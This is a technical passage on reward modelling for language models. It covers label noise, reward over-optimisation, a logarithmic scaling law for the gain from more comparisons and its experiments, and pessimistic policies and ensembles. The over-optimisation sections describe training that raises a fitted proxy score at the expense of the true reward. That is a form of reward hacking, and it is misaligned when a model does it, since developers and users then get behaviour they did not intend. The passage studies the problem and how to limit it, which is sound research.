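where V is the variance of the true score differences. Suppose V is 0.4 and there are 125,000 comparisons. Raising the flip rate from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the share of the gain from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent with 20 weights, but from 89 to 71 per cent with 2,000.

A systematic error, such as a tendency to favour long answers, has a similar effect if its direction is perpendicular to the true weights, but more labels do not reduce it.

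### When more optimisation lowers the true reward

In this linear case, the true reward still rises as √K, but more slowly than it could. In real training, it can fall. Suppose annotators prefer 200-word answers to 100-word ones and the data contain no answers of 2,000 words. A linear score fitted to these data keeps rising with length, although people would dislike the longest answers. *Reward over-optimisation* means increasing the fitted score at the expense of the true reward.

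In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model to label comparisons, trained other reward models on those labels, and optimised language models against them. As the optimised model diverged from the original, the gold reward first rose, roughly as the square root of the divergence, and then fell. They also varied the number of comparisons but did not find a simple formula for its effect.

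Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a random share p of all answers is suitable for any given prompt. If developers have n comparisons (M in the paper) and a divergence budget of K, the average gain over the starting model is at most

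σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The gain therefore grows with the square root of the divergence budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. For example, with p = 0.01 and an ample divergence budget, the limit is 3.3σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ for a million, an increase of 37 per cent for a hundred times as much data.

The proof treats the two limits separately. The starting model chooses answers without information about their rewards, so its average gain is zero. A standard inequality, which limits how much an average can change for a given divergence, shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest of these bounds is σ√(2K).

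The limit from the data follows from counting answers. A set of n comparisons involves at most 2n answers, of which about 2pn are suitable for a given prompt. In this model, the labels contain no information about answers that were not compared, so choosing one of those gives no gain on average. Developers can therefore do no better than find the best of the 2pn suitable answers. The largest of m normally distributed rewards is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average, which explains the logarithm in the limit.

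Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this limit. It takes about √(2n) answers, compares every pair once and ranks the answers by their share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, this gives 774 answers with 773 comparisons each, so random errors in the labels largely average out. The method then selects the highest-ranked suitable answer from a random group small enough to stay within the divergence budget. Its gain has almost the same formula, with p√(2n) in place of 1 + 2pn. Because the logarithm of √n is half that of n, the two limits differ by a factor of at most about √2 when n is large.

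The formula has the same form when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the guaranteed gain is multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise. The proof is little help in estimating how much reward is lost to noise in practice, because its bound on the loss from wrong rankings is still more than 30,000σ at 300,000 comparisons when the noise scale equals σ. The theory also doesn't cover the effect of parameter count, because it includes no features or fitted weights.

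### Testing the logarithmic law

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply all the labels in their experiments. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 labelled comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and selected the answer that the small model scored highest from sets of up to 8,192. They recorded the highest average gain, as measured by the 70B model.

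They repeated the experiment with noisy labels for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, but not for the 4B model. They drew each noisy label from the Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6 per cent of the labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the peak gain explained by a curve of the form a√(log n) + b.

| Reward model | Original labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.992 | 0.951 |
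| 1.7B | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 4B | 0.972 | Not tested |

The results were similar when the researchers reweighted all the answers by score instead of selecting one. The paper's summary gives the fit as 97 to 99 per cent, but this range covers only the original labels. With noise, the fit was 95 to 96 per cent.

There is strong evidence that returns diminish, since curves proportional to n or √n fitted much worse, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log n) and log n have nearly the same shape, and log n fitted the noisy results of the 0.6B model slightly better, with an R² of 0.954. R² measures only how well the curve's shape fits. Noise could greatly reduce the gain at every n and still leave a high R², so these figures do not show whether noise did more damage in the larger model.

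The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. Each answer appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theoretical method averages out noise by comparing each answer hundreds of times. If noise averaged out in the experiment, it must have done so through features that different answers share, which the theory leaves out. Finally, the 70B model both provided the labels and measured the final reward, so the labels had none of the systematic errors of human annotators, or at least none that the test could detect.

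If the law holds, the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Selecting the best of N answers uses a divergence of about log N − 1 when N is large. So with ten times as many comparisons, developers could select from about ten times as many answers under the upper limit, or about three times as many with the method Aouad and colleagues construct.

### Pessimistic policies

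A divergence budget restricts all changes to the language model, even those the data support well. A *pessimistic policy* instead maximises the lowest score that is plausible given the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that a policy trained on ordinary maximum-likelihood scores can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, as Aouad and colleagues note.

In the earlier example with three options, maximum likelihood put option 3 infinitely far above option 1 if option 3 won their only comparison. But an option that wins only 5 per cent of the time could win a single comparison. At that level of caution, the lowest plausible score for option 3 is 2.9 below that of option 1, so the pessimistic policy chooses option 1. Option 3 would have to win five comparisons without a loss before the policy preferred it.

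For a linear score, let φ be the average difference in features between a policy's answers and a set of reference answers. Let Σ be the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the compared pairs, and let b be a limit on the estimation error that holds with high probability. The lowest plausible score of the policy, relative to the reference answers, is

ŵ·φ − b √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

The penalty is large if the policy changes features that seldom differed within the compared pairs. It also grows with the noise h and the parameter count d, because it depends on b, which is about 2√(d/n)/(1 − 2h) for nearly equal pairs.

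If the true weights are among the plausible ones, no policy's true score is below its lowest plausible score. The pessimistic policy has the highest such score, so its true score can fall short of any other policy's by at most

2b √(φ*ᵀΣ⁻¹φ*),

where φ* belongs to the policy used for comparison. This is the *coverage condition*: the guarantee is useful if the data cover the differences between a good policy's answers and the reference answers. They need not cover every answer that training might otherwise find. If the data don't cover any good policy, the pessimistic policy may be safe but poor, because it avoids good answers that nobody has compared.

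Pessimism does not help much when the data cover every direction equally well. The penalty then depends only on how far the policy moves, so the best direction is still that of the fitted weights. With r = 1, the language model gets only 71 per cent of the attainable gain for a given distance. With r = 9, the typical error is 95 per cent of the length of the fitted vector. A limit b only slightly above this would stop the language model from moving at all, although moving along the fitted weights would achieve 32 per cent of the attainable gain.

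The penalty is hard to calculate when developers train the whole network, because Σ then has billions of rows and columns, and most directions have no data. Developers can instead train several reward models and treat an answer cautiously when their scores differ. Such *ensembles* can reduce over-optimisation, according to work that Aouad and colleagues cite, but do not eliminate it. Like the corrections for wrong labels, they cannot detect an error that most annotators share.
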